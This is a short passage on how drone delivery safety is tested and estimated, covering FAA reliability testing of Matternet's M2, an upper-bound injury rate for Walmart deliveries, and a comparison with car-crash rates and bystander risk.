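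The nearest equivalent is the FAA's durability and reliability testing, in which a drone has to complete many flights without a failure that makes it crash or lose control. The FAA certified Matternet's M2 delivery drone this way in 2022. The tests had to cover the number of aircraft per pilot, so they examined pilot and aircraft together at least to some extent. But planned flights with a prepared crew are more like Uber's 50,000 uneventful loops than a storm in which every drone needs help.

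If none of Walmart's first million drone deliveries had injured anyone, the true rate could still be as high as three injuries per million deliveries. That rate might be acceptable. If each delivery replaced a five-mile car trip, the deliveries would have replaced 5 million miles of driving, which would have led to about 19 injury crashes at the human rate on Waymo's website. The people at risk are different, though, because a falling drone could hit someone who hadn't ordered anything.
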